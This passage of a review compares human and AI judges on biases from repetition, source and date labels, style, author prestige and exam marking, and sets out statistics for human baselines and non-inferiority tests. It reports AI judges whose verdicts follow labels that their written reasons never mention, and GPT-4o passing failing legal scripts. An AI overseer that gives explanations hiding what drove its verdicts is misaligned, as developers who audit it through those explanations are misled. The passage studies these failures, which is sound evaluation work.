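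All four small models learned from large amounts of human text, and an exact repetition should be easy for any of them to predict, yet only two gave repeated statements much higher truth ratings. This is some evidence that neither predictability nor imitation of human text is enough to produce the effect. Differences in training, or in how the models handled the role of a social media user, must also matter.

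To separate repetition from predictability directly, researchers could write each claim in both predictable and unusual wording, keeping the meaning the same, and show each version only once. If fluency affects truth ratings through probability, the predictable version should be rated as more likely to be true, and the gap in ratings should track the gap in log-probability. Researchers could then tell the model that a program had chosen at random which statements to repeat. People discount how hard a text is to read when the cause is obviously irrelevant, such as a printer low on toner. A model that relies on fluency might similarly discount the ease of a repeated statement.

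### Labels that judges do not mention

Three further studies tested how labels and style affect AI judges, but did not test people. They can show that a judge fails the invariance standard, but not whether it fails human parity, because the same cue might have changed more or fewer human verdicts.

The fallacy study shows how much the human baseline matters. Claude rated sound comments about 0.3 points lower under the AI label, which would simply look like a bias if the study had no human group. The drop looks minor compared with people's 0.95-point shift for fallacious comments, but serious compared with their near-zero shift for sound ones.

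Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two responses and give a brief reason. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Each pair appeared twice, with the labels swapped the second time.

GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 62% of the time when it was labeled "expert" and the second was labeled "unknown source", but 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. Dates had a larger effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was dated 2025 and the second 1950, but 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. The judges' reasons referred to qualities such as clarity and completeness, and none mentioned a label.

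The 18-point difference for the expert label combines two effects, because the swap takes the label from one answer and gives it to the other. If the two effects are equal, an expert label adds about 9 points compared with no difference in labels. Opposite changes also cancel out in this calculation, so more than 18 of the 100 verdicts may have changed. The smaller differences in the study, such as 7 points for "human" over "unknown", could be due to chance.

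Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and found the same ranking of sources, with experts first, then humans, language models and unknown sources. The judges almost never mentioned the source in their reasons. Results for dates varied more. In this table, a shift is the percentage-point change in how often the judge chose the first response when the dates were swapped, and a mention is the share of reasons that referred to the date.

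| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Factual answers: mentions | Stories: shift | Stories: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on stories and never mentioned the date.

Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the date when judging factual answers, but their verdicts shifted about as much as those of the judges that never mentioned it. Mentioning the cue therefore did not stop it from affecting the verdict. When judging stories, the same two models kept most of their bias but almost never mentioned dates, so a judge that mentions a cue in one task may not mention it in another.

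The date label may be relevant to factual questions, since an explanation from 1950 could well be out of date. A preference for newer stories is harder to justify. But even a judge with a good reason to use the date should state that reason. A developer who checks an AI overseer by reading its explanations will miss the effect of any label those explanations leave out. Swapping the labels and comparing verdicts, as these experiments did, would reveal that effect.

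The task format may have made the judges less likely to mention the labels. The prompt printed in *The Silent Judge* has the judge give its choice before its reason, so the reason cannot have guided the choice. The prompt also asks why the chosen response is better, which invites remarks about its content. A judge that reasons at length before deciding might mention labels more often but still follow them just as closely.

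People might be no more open than AI judges about what influenced them, since readers who find a clearly printed claim more believable usually do not know that the print affected their judgment. To compare the two, researchers would have to give people the same pairs with swapped labels and ask for written reasons. Repeating the experiment with current models would also be worthwhile, because some of the CALM biases are weaker in newer judges.

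### Style and substance in research ideas

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested judges that rate scientific ideas. Systems can generate far more research ideas than anyone could test, so a judge's preference for a certain style may decide which ideas get resources. The researchers took 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, for example by making the text longer, grander or more confident. Others removed the supporting content, added a logical flaw or supplied useful detail.

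The style index is the average size of the change in score when only the style changes. The substance rate is how often a version with better content scores higher than one with worse content. The adversarial rate is how often a strong idea in plain language scores higher than a weak one in impressive language.

The formula for the style index compares both the styled version and a neutral paraphrase with a plain version of the idea, then takes the absolute difference between the two changes:

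|(styled − plain) − (paraphrase − plain)| = |styled − paraphrase|

The plain version's score cancels out, so the index is the average distance between the scores for the styled version and the paraphrase. Because the index ignores direction, it does not distinguish a consistent preference for grand language from random variation in the scores. A judge that sometimes raised and sometimes lowered its score for the same style would have a high index without favoring that style.

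Ji and colleagues point out that, at the other extreme, a judge that gives almost every idea the same score will have a very low style index, even though its scores contain no information about quality. The fallacy study raised the same issue, which is why the researchers also report the other two measures.

Direct judging had a style index of 0.566, a substance rate of 0.504 and an adversarial rate of 0.554. The last two rates count ties as failures, so values near 0.5 do not necessarily mean the judges were guessing. A judge that gave equal scores to 30% of pairs and ranked the better idea higher in 50% would be right in five out of seven of the pairs it separated. Without the number of ties, we cannot tell whether the judges were guessing or using too few different scores. Both would be a problem for choosing between ideas, but a finer scale might fix the second.

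The researchers then added a module that identifies the style of a text and gives the judge instructions on what to disregard. The substance rate rose to 0.759 and the adversarial rate to 0.899, while the style index fell only to 0.501. The judges became much better at ranking good ideas above bad ones but remained almost as sensitive to style. Some of the improvement may be specific to this test, because the module labels the type of version it detects. If those types include the deliberately hollow and flawed ones, the labels may have revealed to the judge which ideas were weak.

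Some of the changes in style may also have altered the content. An overconfident version makes stronger claims than the original, and a version that stresses applications may promise benefits the original did not mention. A careful reviewer could reasonably give these versions different scores from the original. Human ratings of the same versions would help with this problem and with the question of parity, especially if reviewers also marked which versions they thought made the same scientific claim.

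## Peer review and exam marking by people and by AI

The people in the experiments so far lost little by judging badly, and few of them were experts. Journal reviewers and professional examiners are trained, and their verdicts affect careers, so studies of their work can show whether expertise and real stakes reduce the biases found in the laboratory. But these studies seldom have a known right answer, and they rarely give people and AI judges the same material under the same conditions.

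### One manuscript under two names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on prestige in peer review. It used a finance manuscript co-written by two members of the research team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher at the same university with 42. The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited 3,299 researchers to review the manuscript, and 534 wrote reports. Each reviewer saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

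The main comparison covers 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, so a name could not affect who agreed to review.

| Author shown | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Scoring the recommendations from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept) gives averages of 2.57 for Smith, 1.77 for no name and 1.47 for Inoua. The gap between the two names is about 1.2 standard deviations, roughly three times the gap between the scientist and the guru in the Einstein effect experiment, so expertise evidently did little to protect these reviewers from being swayed by the author's name.

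The Nobel laureate's name changed reviewers' answers even to questions they could answer from the paper itself, such as whether the data supported the conclusions. It is reasonable to expect more from a laureate before reading a paper, but these reviewers had the whole paper to judge. The experiment's main weakness is that it used a single manuscript, on which even the reviewers who saw no name were divided. A famous author might make much less difference to reviews of a clearly good or clearly bad paper. The reviewers also knew that their reports were part of a study, although not what it was testing.

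In ordinary single-blind review, reviewers learn the author's name before they agree to review. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% accepted an invitation that named Smith, 30.7% accepted one that named no author, and 28.5% accepted one that named Inoua. Reviewers who knew Inoua was the author when they accepted were milder than those who learned the name only after accepting, and among them Inoua's disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant. The human baseline therefore depends partly on how a journal recruits its reviewers. An AI judge reviews whatever an editor sends it, so self-selection cannot make its reviews milder.

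### Famous names and AI reviewers

In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on four models, all since superseded. They took three papers from each of 110 economics journals and made 27 versions of each paper: one anonymous, 20 with different authors and 6 with different institutions. Each model rated every version once, from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is), as if reviewing for a leading journal. The table shows how much some of the names and institutions changed the rating compared with the anonymous version.

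| Name or institution | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top male economists | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Top female economists | +0.29 | −0.04 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| Invented male names | +0.09 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Invented female names | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Chulalongkorn University, Thailand | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

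Three of the four models favored famous economists, and all four favored MIT. Famous women gained less than famous men, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues call a penalty for women, but invented female names did about as well as invented male ones. The five top-ranked women may be less famous than the five top-ranked men, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of gender from the effect of fame.

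These effects are large compared with the models' response to quality. GPT-4o mini's ratings were 0.30 points lower for papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th than for papers from the top 25. A famous man's name raised ratings by more than that, 0.39 points. Journal rank is only a rough guide to a paper's quality, but it gives a sense of scale that the human experiment cannot, because that experiment used a single manuscript.

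Whether people or models are more susceptible depends on how we measure the effect. The next table shows the effect of a famous man's name compared with no name, first as a share of the scale's range, then in standard deviations.

| Judge | Gain in points | Share of scale | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.80 (of 3) | 27% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.39 (of 5) | 8% | 0.7 |
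| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 (of 5) | 8% | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 (of 5) | 5% | 0.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.03 (of 5) | 1% | 0.0 |

People were more than three times as susceptible as GPT-4o mini when the effect is measured as a share of the scale, but only slightly more susceptible when it is measured in standard deviations. Neither comparison is fair. The human standard deviation reflects disagreement between reviewers of one paper, while the models' reflects differences between papers. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also warn against comparing their effects directly with those of Huber and colleagues, because the papers in their study had already passed peer review and the finance manuscript had not.

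The practical consequences also differ between people and models. GPT-4o mini's average rating in a larger experiment with anonymous papers was 3.69, between "major revision" and "minor revision", so an extra 0.39 points would seldom save a paper from rejection. Llama's average was 5.72 out of 6, which left little room for a famous name to raise it. The human reviewers who saw no name were almost evenly split on whether to reject, so a name could easily change the decision. A fair test would give new manuscripts to both people and models, with the same names and the same four recommendations to choose from.

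AI judges do not always favor high status. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who could send a paper, a dataset or a CV to only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to choose the person from the Global South, mostly when that person's country was poorer. Two small models, from Google and Meta, preferred the Global North. Financial need is arguably relevant to this decision, unlike an author's fame in peer review. Still, the result shows a weakness in the human-parity standard, because a model may have a smaller bias than people but in the opposite direction, and so harm people whom human judges treat fairly.

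### A flawed paper sent to 304 journals

Nobody knows whether the finance manuscript deserved publication, so we can't tell from the experiment which reviewers were right. For *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (Science, 2013), the journalist John Bohannon avoided this problem by writing a paper that plainly deserved rejection. He sent versions of it to 304 open-access journals, most of which charge authors a fee to publish.

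The paper claimed that a chemical from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells, and more so at higher doses, but its graph showed the same small effect at every dose. The treated cells had also received a lot of alcohol, which is toxic to cells, and the comparison cells had not. In a second experiment, on radiotherapy, the comparison cells had received no radiation, so the experiment could not show whether the chemical had any effect.

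Of the 255 journals that reached a decision, 157 (62%) accepted the paper. About 60% of the decisions showed no sign of review, so the acceptance rate is not the miss rate of expert reviewers. Among the 106 journals that visibly reviewed the paper, 70% accepted it, and most of their comments concerned layout and language. Only 36 submissions drew comments on the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those papers anyway. Replacing the reviewers with an AI judge could not have prevented these 16 acceptances, since the reviewers had already found problems.

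The acceptance rate was also higher for publishers on a list of suspected "predatory" companies (82%) than for those in a leading directory of open-access journals (45%). An AI reviewer that accepted 50% of such papers would do better than the first group but worse than the second. Journals that charge for publication also have a financial reason to accept weak papers, so they are a doubtful standard for an AI reviewer with no such incentive.

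Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013) notes that Bohannon's test had no control group of traditional subscription journals, a limitation he accepted. Like BullshitBench, the test included no sound material, so the results cannot show whether journals that rejected the fake papers recognised their flaws or were strict with all submissions.

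### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested how often its experts agree in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) revisits the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second. In 2021, the committees did not know which papers were duplicated, and reviewers did not see authors' names.

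| Year | Papers | Both accepted | Both rejected | Split decision | Accepted papers that the other committee rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 166 | 22 | 101 | 43 (25.9%) | 49.5% |
| 2021 | 882 | 99 | 580 | 203 (23.0%) | 50.6% |

About half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the process. The committees still did better than chance. If each had accepted a random 22.7% of papers, the average rate in the 2021 experiment, the expected share of split decisions would have been

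2 × 0.227 × (1 − 0.227) = 0.351, or 35.1%.

The observed split rate of 23.0% is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. It may slightly understate the committees' disagreement, since the "both rejected" column includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Without them, the split rate is 26.6%. But many disagreements concerned borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues did not count splits where the committee had marked its decision as one that could go the other way, the rate fell to 16.0%.

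Agreement was worse for rarer verdicts. The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, with only 3 in common. They flagged 23 and 22 papers for an ethics review, again with 3 in common. Many AI overseers also have to choose which cases need closer scrutiny, and the human baseline for agreement on such choices is very low here.

Raw agreement with people is a poor test of an AI judge. The two committees agreed on 77.0% of papers in 2021, but a program that rejected every paper without reading it would have agreed with a committee 77.3% of the time. By this measure, it would have matched human experts. A useful comparison must at least correct for chance. Chehbouni and colleagues describe a related problem with correlations, which can look artificially high when the human raters are uncertain.

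Two committees may disagree without either being wrong. Co-authors in a related survey disagreed roughly a third of the time about which of their joint papers was better, so there may be no single right answer about a paper's quality. Averaging the views of more reviewers would reduce random differences, but it would not correct prestige bias if they all favored the same famous author.

### AI reviews at a 2026 conference

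The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence has tried AI review on a much larger scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote a clearly labeled review of each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, at under a dollar per paper. The system gave no scores or recommendations, and every paper still had human reviewers. Submissions were anonymous, so the system was not given famous names that could have biased its reviews. Pataranutaporn and colleagues recommend that any journal using AI reviewers also anonymize submissions.

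Authors and conference reviewers returned 5,834 questionnaires rating human and AI reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored better on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage (0.67 points) for identifying technical errors. They scored worse on the other three, as respondents thought they were more likely to dwell on minor issues, contain technical errors of their own and make unhelpful suggestions. The most common written complaint was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and importance. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and senior committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

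These opinions are weak evidence that the AI reviews were accurate. Respondents chose whether to answer, and a long, orderly review may seem more accurate than it is. The preference for AI reviews was also stronger among authors than among reviewers, and authors have a stake in how their work is reviewed.

Biswas and colleagues also measured accuracy more directly by having a language model plant 783 errors, one at a time, in papers from the previous year's conference. Another model then checked whether each review identified the error. The full system, which examined a paper in several stages, found 64% of the errors, while a single prompt found 43%, so a model's miss rate depends heavily on the reviewing procedure. The full system caught 76% of errors in technical correctness but only 45% of errors about the work's significance, which fits the written complaints.

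No human reviewers looked for the same errors, so the system's miss rate of 36% has no human baseline. Bohannon's result, in which about a third of the journals that reviewed the paper noticed its scientific problems, is a poor substitute because those problems were cruder and the reviewers worked for very different publications. The test of the system also did not count objections to things that were correct.

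### A Polish legal exam

Marking an exam is closer to what AI judges usually do, since examiners have a model answer and a fixed number of points for each criterion. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI marker with the official committee for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Three models took the written part of the 2025 entrance exam, drafting a ruling on a given case. The committee marked their scripts by its usual standards. GPT-4o then marked the same scripts using criteria from the committee's documents and a summary of the correct legal analysis.

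| Script written by | Substance, out of 90: committee | Substance: GPT-4o | Style, out of 10: committee | Style: GPT-4o | Total: committee | Total: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 85 |

With a pass mark of 50, the committee failed all three scripts and GPT-4o passed them all comfortably. Their totals differed by 51, 60 and 77 points. They disagreed most over the use of legal provisions, for which the committee gave every script 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave every script 28. Some scripts cited provisions that do not exist.

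GPT-4o was lenient and poor at telling the scripts apart. Its marks covered a range of only 5 points, compared with 29 for the committee's. Subtracting the average difference of 63 points would lower its totals to about 25, 27 and 22. All three scripts would then fail, but the marks still wouldn't show how much worse the committee thought Bielik's script was.

Marks for style account for very little of the gap, only 1 point for each of the first two scripts and 5 for Bielik's. Style could also have raised the marks for substance. Karp and colleagues believe that GPT-4o overvalued polish and length, and the committee admitted that the scripts had looked legally sound at first glance. But style probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the committee found Bielik's script so brief that it was hard to understand and gave it 3 out of 10 for style, while GPT-4o still gave it 77 out of 90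 for substance. General leniency fits that result better than a preference for good prose. Measuring the effect of style would require controlled rewrites of each script, like those in the tests of research ideas.

The committee's marks are also an imperfect standard. Its members knew that AI had written the scripts, because the law did not allow the researchers to hide this. An AI label can lower people's trust in a text, but the members said the scripts were too poor for the label to matter. No second committee marked the scripts, so it is unknown how much two groups of experts would differ. Even so, citing a nonexistent law is an error by any reasonable standard, and ordinary disagreement between examiners is unlikely to explain gaps of 51 points or more.

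The larger limitation is that the comparison covers three failing scripts and one marker, GPT-4o, a model from 2024. GPT-4o did not mark any human candidates' scripts, so we cannot tell whether it would have given a good ruling a higher mark than a bad one. Karp and colleagues also cite some research suggesting that AI judges favor text written by AI, which would have raised all three marks. A current model and a second committee could independently mark a mixture of passing and failing scripts by human candidates. That would show how far the model differs from the examiners and how far the examiners differ from one another.

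## What a human baseline must measure

Many of the comparisons so far were hard to interpret because people and models judged different material or followed different instructions, a common weakness in tests of AI. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, wrote a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines, then used it to review 115 existing baselines. They conclude that these are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and models.

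*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) draws on some of this work to set reporting rules for AI developers. The rules cover tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, but most would suit any human baseline. A developer should state how many people took the test, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. The developer should also report their scores with a measure of uncertainty, the time, tools and incentives they had, and any differences between their test and the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as thresholds set by an expert panel.

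Developers do not yet fully follow these rules. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports from the spring of 2025 against them. Many details appeared inconsistently, and a few were missing from all three.

McCaslin and colleagues warn that poorly motivated participants produce a baseline that is too low, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. With AI judges, a low baseline makes the model look better than it is, so a company that wants to replace its human reviewers has little incentive to pay for a strong one.

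### Choosing the comparison group

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) recommend a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to US high school) as a general-purpose comparison group. They want to capture both the wide range of human ability and the knowledge people usually acquire through schooling.

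Such a sample would suit a test of whether readers notice fallacies in comments on the news. It would be a poor baseline for an AI judge that reviews finance papers or marks legal exams, which should be compared with the people who would otherwise do that work, not with random adults. Training can matter a lot. The meaningless equation impressed people with humanities degrees but had no clear effect on mathematicians and scientists.

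The baseline also depends on whether people judge alone or together. Suppose three reviewers each miss 30% of flawed items and wrongly reject 10% of sound ones. If their errors are independent, the rule for combining their votes changes the baseline considerably.

| Human baseline | Flawed items missed | Sound items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 22% | 3% |
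| Rejection if any of the three objects | 3% | 27% |

An AI judge that misses 15% of flawed items is better than one reviewer on this measure, but much worse than a panel in which any member can reject. Real reviewers tend to overlook some of the same flaws, so a real panel would gain less than the table suggests.

Comparing a model with the best person in a group can mislead, because the top score partly reflects luck. Suppose 15 experts each catch 70% of flaws in the long run. If each checks 50 flawed items, the top scorer will typically catch about 81%. Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify, and they use the 99th percentile of the sample as their example of near-top performance. A researcher who wants to compare a model with the best person should test that person again on new items, since luck will not carry over.

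### Matching the conditions

Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools. The 2023 profundity study departed from this when it gave GPT-4 labeled examples of nonsense that its human comparison group had never seen. But identical conditions are not always practical, because people may need a survey form or a shorter test. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose such changes.

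Deciding how much help people should get is harder. McCaslin and colleagues want a test to bring out people's real ability. In their invented example of a good report, experts have eight hours, internet access and $200 an hour, with bonuses for high scores. By contrast, the testers in Anthropic's experiment on dangerous commands had to decide in the middle of a coding session, sometimes after dozens of other requests.

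Testing people under ordinary working conditions shows what would change if a company replaced them with an AI judge today. Testing rested, well-paid people who have enough time shows what careful human review could achieve. A company that tests only under ordinary conditions may overlook the option of improving those conditions for its reviewers.

A model may have seen published test items, such as the 2015 pseudo-profound sentences, during training. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend private items that an independent party has checked. Private items need their own human ratings, because the average rating of the 2015 sentences is a poor guide to how people would rate new ones. Researchers can also give old and new items to a model and to people who have seen neither. If the model does better on the old items and people do not, it has probably seen them before.

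### One model among many people

Researchers often run a model many times, as in the profundity study, which ran each experiment 20 times. Repeated runs show how much one model's answers vary, which is worth knowing because, as Burnell and colleagues point out, the same task can produce very different results on different runs. But they don't show how other models would answer, so twenty runs of one model are not equivalent to twenty people.

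Treating a model's runs as if they were different people can also make a small difference look important. Suppose a model rates the ten pseudo-profound sentences 20 times, averaging 2.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. The 232 Americans in the 2015 sample averaged 2.29, with a standard deviation of 0.82 between people. The difference of 0.31 is more than five times its standard error, so it would be highly significant in an ordinary test. Yet if the Americans' scores follow a bell curve, about 35% of those people are more receptive than the model.

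Burnell and colleagues propose reporting the percentage of people the system outperforms. The researcher averages the model's scores over its runs and finds where that average falls among the individual human scores. In this example, the model is more receptive than about 65% of people. With 232 people, the margin of error on that percentage is about 6 points either way. With 15 people, it would be about 24 points, so the model could be anywhere from fairly typical to unusually receptive.

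To find a model's percentile for susceptibility, researchers need to measure how much the cue shifts each person's judgments, so each person has to judge items both with and without it. In the study of fallacies and source labels, each participant saw only one kind of label, so the results cannot show how many people the human label affected. The same average effect could come from a few very susceptible people or many slightly susceptible ones.

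### Tasks on which people hardly agree

A human baseline is hard to define when people give conflicting answers. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with the amount expected by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If raters disagree in 40% of pairs and chance alone would produce disagreement in 50%, then α is 1 − 0.40/0.50 = 0.20. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

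*Machine Bullshit* reports low agreement between people, as measured by alpha. In its main study, 1,200 Americans read replies from AI assistants in 30 scenarios. Each person checked one reply for one kind of bullshit, and ten people checked each combination of reply and kind. The kinds were empty rhetoric (flowery language without substance), paltering (true statements that mislead), unverified claims and weasel words (vague qualifiers such as "may help"). The AI judge was OpenAI's o3-mini.

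| Kind of bullshit | α between people | Estimated reliability of ten people | Judge matched majority | Match corrected for chance (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 0.69 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 0.69 | 70% | 0.41 |
| Paltering | 0.11 | 0.55 | 70% | 0.39 |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 0.24 | 83% | 0.21 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two judges for chance, much as alpha does. The correction is large for weasel words. The judge matched the majority 83% of the time, but a kappa of 0.21 implies that chance alone would have produced a match about 79% of the time.

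The judge could match the majority fairly well even though individuals barely agreed, because combining opinions cancels out some of their differences. The third column estimates this effect with the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing, which gives the reliability of the average of k raters as kα / (1 + (k − 1)α). Ten people provide a usable standard at an alpha of 0.18 but not at 0.03, the alpha for weasel words, so a judge's disagreement with them on weasel words is weak evidence of an error.

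The judge matched people on every item where at least 80% of them agreed. This is encouraging, but it mainly shows that the judge can handle clear cases, and an overseer also has to decide unclear ones. The paper does not report how many items reached 80% agreement, and there were only 30 items in total for each kind of bullshit.

Two statistical tests address the related question of whether an AI judge can replace a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes one of them, which leaves out each rater in turn and checks whether the AI judge or the omitted rater agrees better with the remaining raters. The judge passes if, after an allowance for its lower cost, it does at least as well as the omitted rater in at least half of these comparisons. The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

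*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces one of three human ratings on each item with the AI judge's rating and recalculates alpha. By default, disagreement (1 − α) may grow by up to 10%. For example, if people have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed group's alpha must be above 0.56 by enough to rule out chance. When prompted to reason step by step, AI judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. All the judges passed on one set of restaurant reviews and none passed on a set about persuasion, so passing on one task is weak evidence that a judge will pass on another.

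The allowance grows as people agree less. In simulations, a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. None of the four kinds of bullshit meets this condition.

Agreement tests cannot reveal a bias that an AI judge shares with human reviewers, which is a more serious limitation for the study of judgment bias. If both favor famous authors, the shared bias can raise their agreement and help the judge pass. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that this problem affects every test that relies on human ratings, although in their simulation of a shared bias, the test still rarely passed judges that made more random errors than people. Items with a known answer, such as papers with planted errors, avoid the problem and let researchers compare miss rates directly.

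### Testing for parity

Researchers sometimes conclude that a model matches people because they found no statistically significant difference. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe this as a common mistake in medicine, and it is easy to make with AI judges. Suppose people and an AI judge each check 100 flawed items. People miss 10 and the AI judge misses 15. The difference is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 14 percentage points, so the AI judge could miss slightly fewer flaws than people or more than twice as many.

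According to *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a non-significant result in comparisons of language models often means only that the test was too small. Treating such a result as evidence of parity rewards poor research, because a small or careless study is more likely to find no significant difference.

A non-inferiority test, a method from medical trials, puts the burden of proof on the AI judge. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable increase in the miss rate over the human rate, and assumes that the AI judge is worse than people by at least that much. The judge passes only if the data rule this out, meaning that the upper confidence limit for the difference in miss rates is below the margin. In the example above, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is about 13 points, so the judge would fail with a margin of 3 points.

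The margin largely determines how many items the test needs. For two separate groups of equal size, a standard formula, which also appears in *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China*, can be written as

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (margin − expected difference)²

Here n is the number of flawed items in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the expected miss rates of people and the AI judge. The value of z₁ depends on the accepted risk of passing a judge that is too poor, and z₂ on the desired chance of passing one that is good enough. For a one-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of success, they are 1.645 and 0.842. If both miss rates are 10% and the margin is 3 points,

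n = 2.487² × (0.09 + 0.09) / 0.03² ≈ 1,240.

People and the AI judge would each have to check a separate set of about 1,240 flawed items, and a judge exactly as good as people would still fail one time in five. The number per group rises to about 11,100 with a margin of 1 point and falls to about 445 with a margin of 5 points. The trial-planning program *artbin*, which uses a slightly different method, gives 457 for the 5-point margin.

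Having both groups judge the same items usually reduces the number needed, because the groups tend to miss some of the same flaws. If half of the flaws each group misses are also missed by the other, about 690 items are enough. The human side may need more judgments than the formula suggests, because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other, so twenty verdicts from one careless reviewer provide less information than one verdict from each of twenty people.

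Choosing a margin means deciding how much harm is acceptable. When people miss 10%, a 3-point margin allows almost a third more misses, even though it is well below the median of 8 points that *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found among trials that used a difference in percentages. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) rejects choosing a margin merely because a trial of feasible size can meet it. Researchers should also set the margin before seeing the data, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises, or they could pick one that the model happens to meet.

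An AI judge can pass the test and still be worse than people. If people miss 10% of 10,000 flawed items and the judge misses 11.5% of another 10,000, the judge is significantly worse but clearly within the 3-point margin. A judge that rejects every item would also pass, so researchers need a second test on sound items.

An AI judge can also get a misleading pass if the flaws are obvious to everyone or too obscure for anyone to find, because its miss rate will then be similar to people's. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), from the FDA, the US drug regulator, describes the same problem in drug trials, where two drugs may look similar because both worked or because neither did. Drug trials can guard against this by including a placebo. A test of AI judges could include a deliberately weak judge, such as a program that sees only the title of each paper. If the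 weak judge also matches people, the items are unsuitable.

### Proving that misses are rare

An AI judge that has no misses in a test may still have a true miss rate above zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate. When p is small, this limit is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

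If a judge catches all of 100 flawed items, that shows only that its miss rate is probably below 3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the judge must catch all of 30,000 flawed items, or all but one of about 47,000.

Under the same rule, we can conclude little from the perfect matches in *Machine Bullshit*. Even if people had reached 80% agreement on all 30 items for one kind of bullshit, the judge could still disagree with majorities that large up to about 10% of the time.

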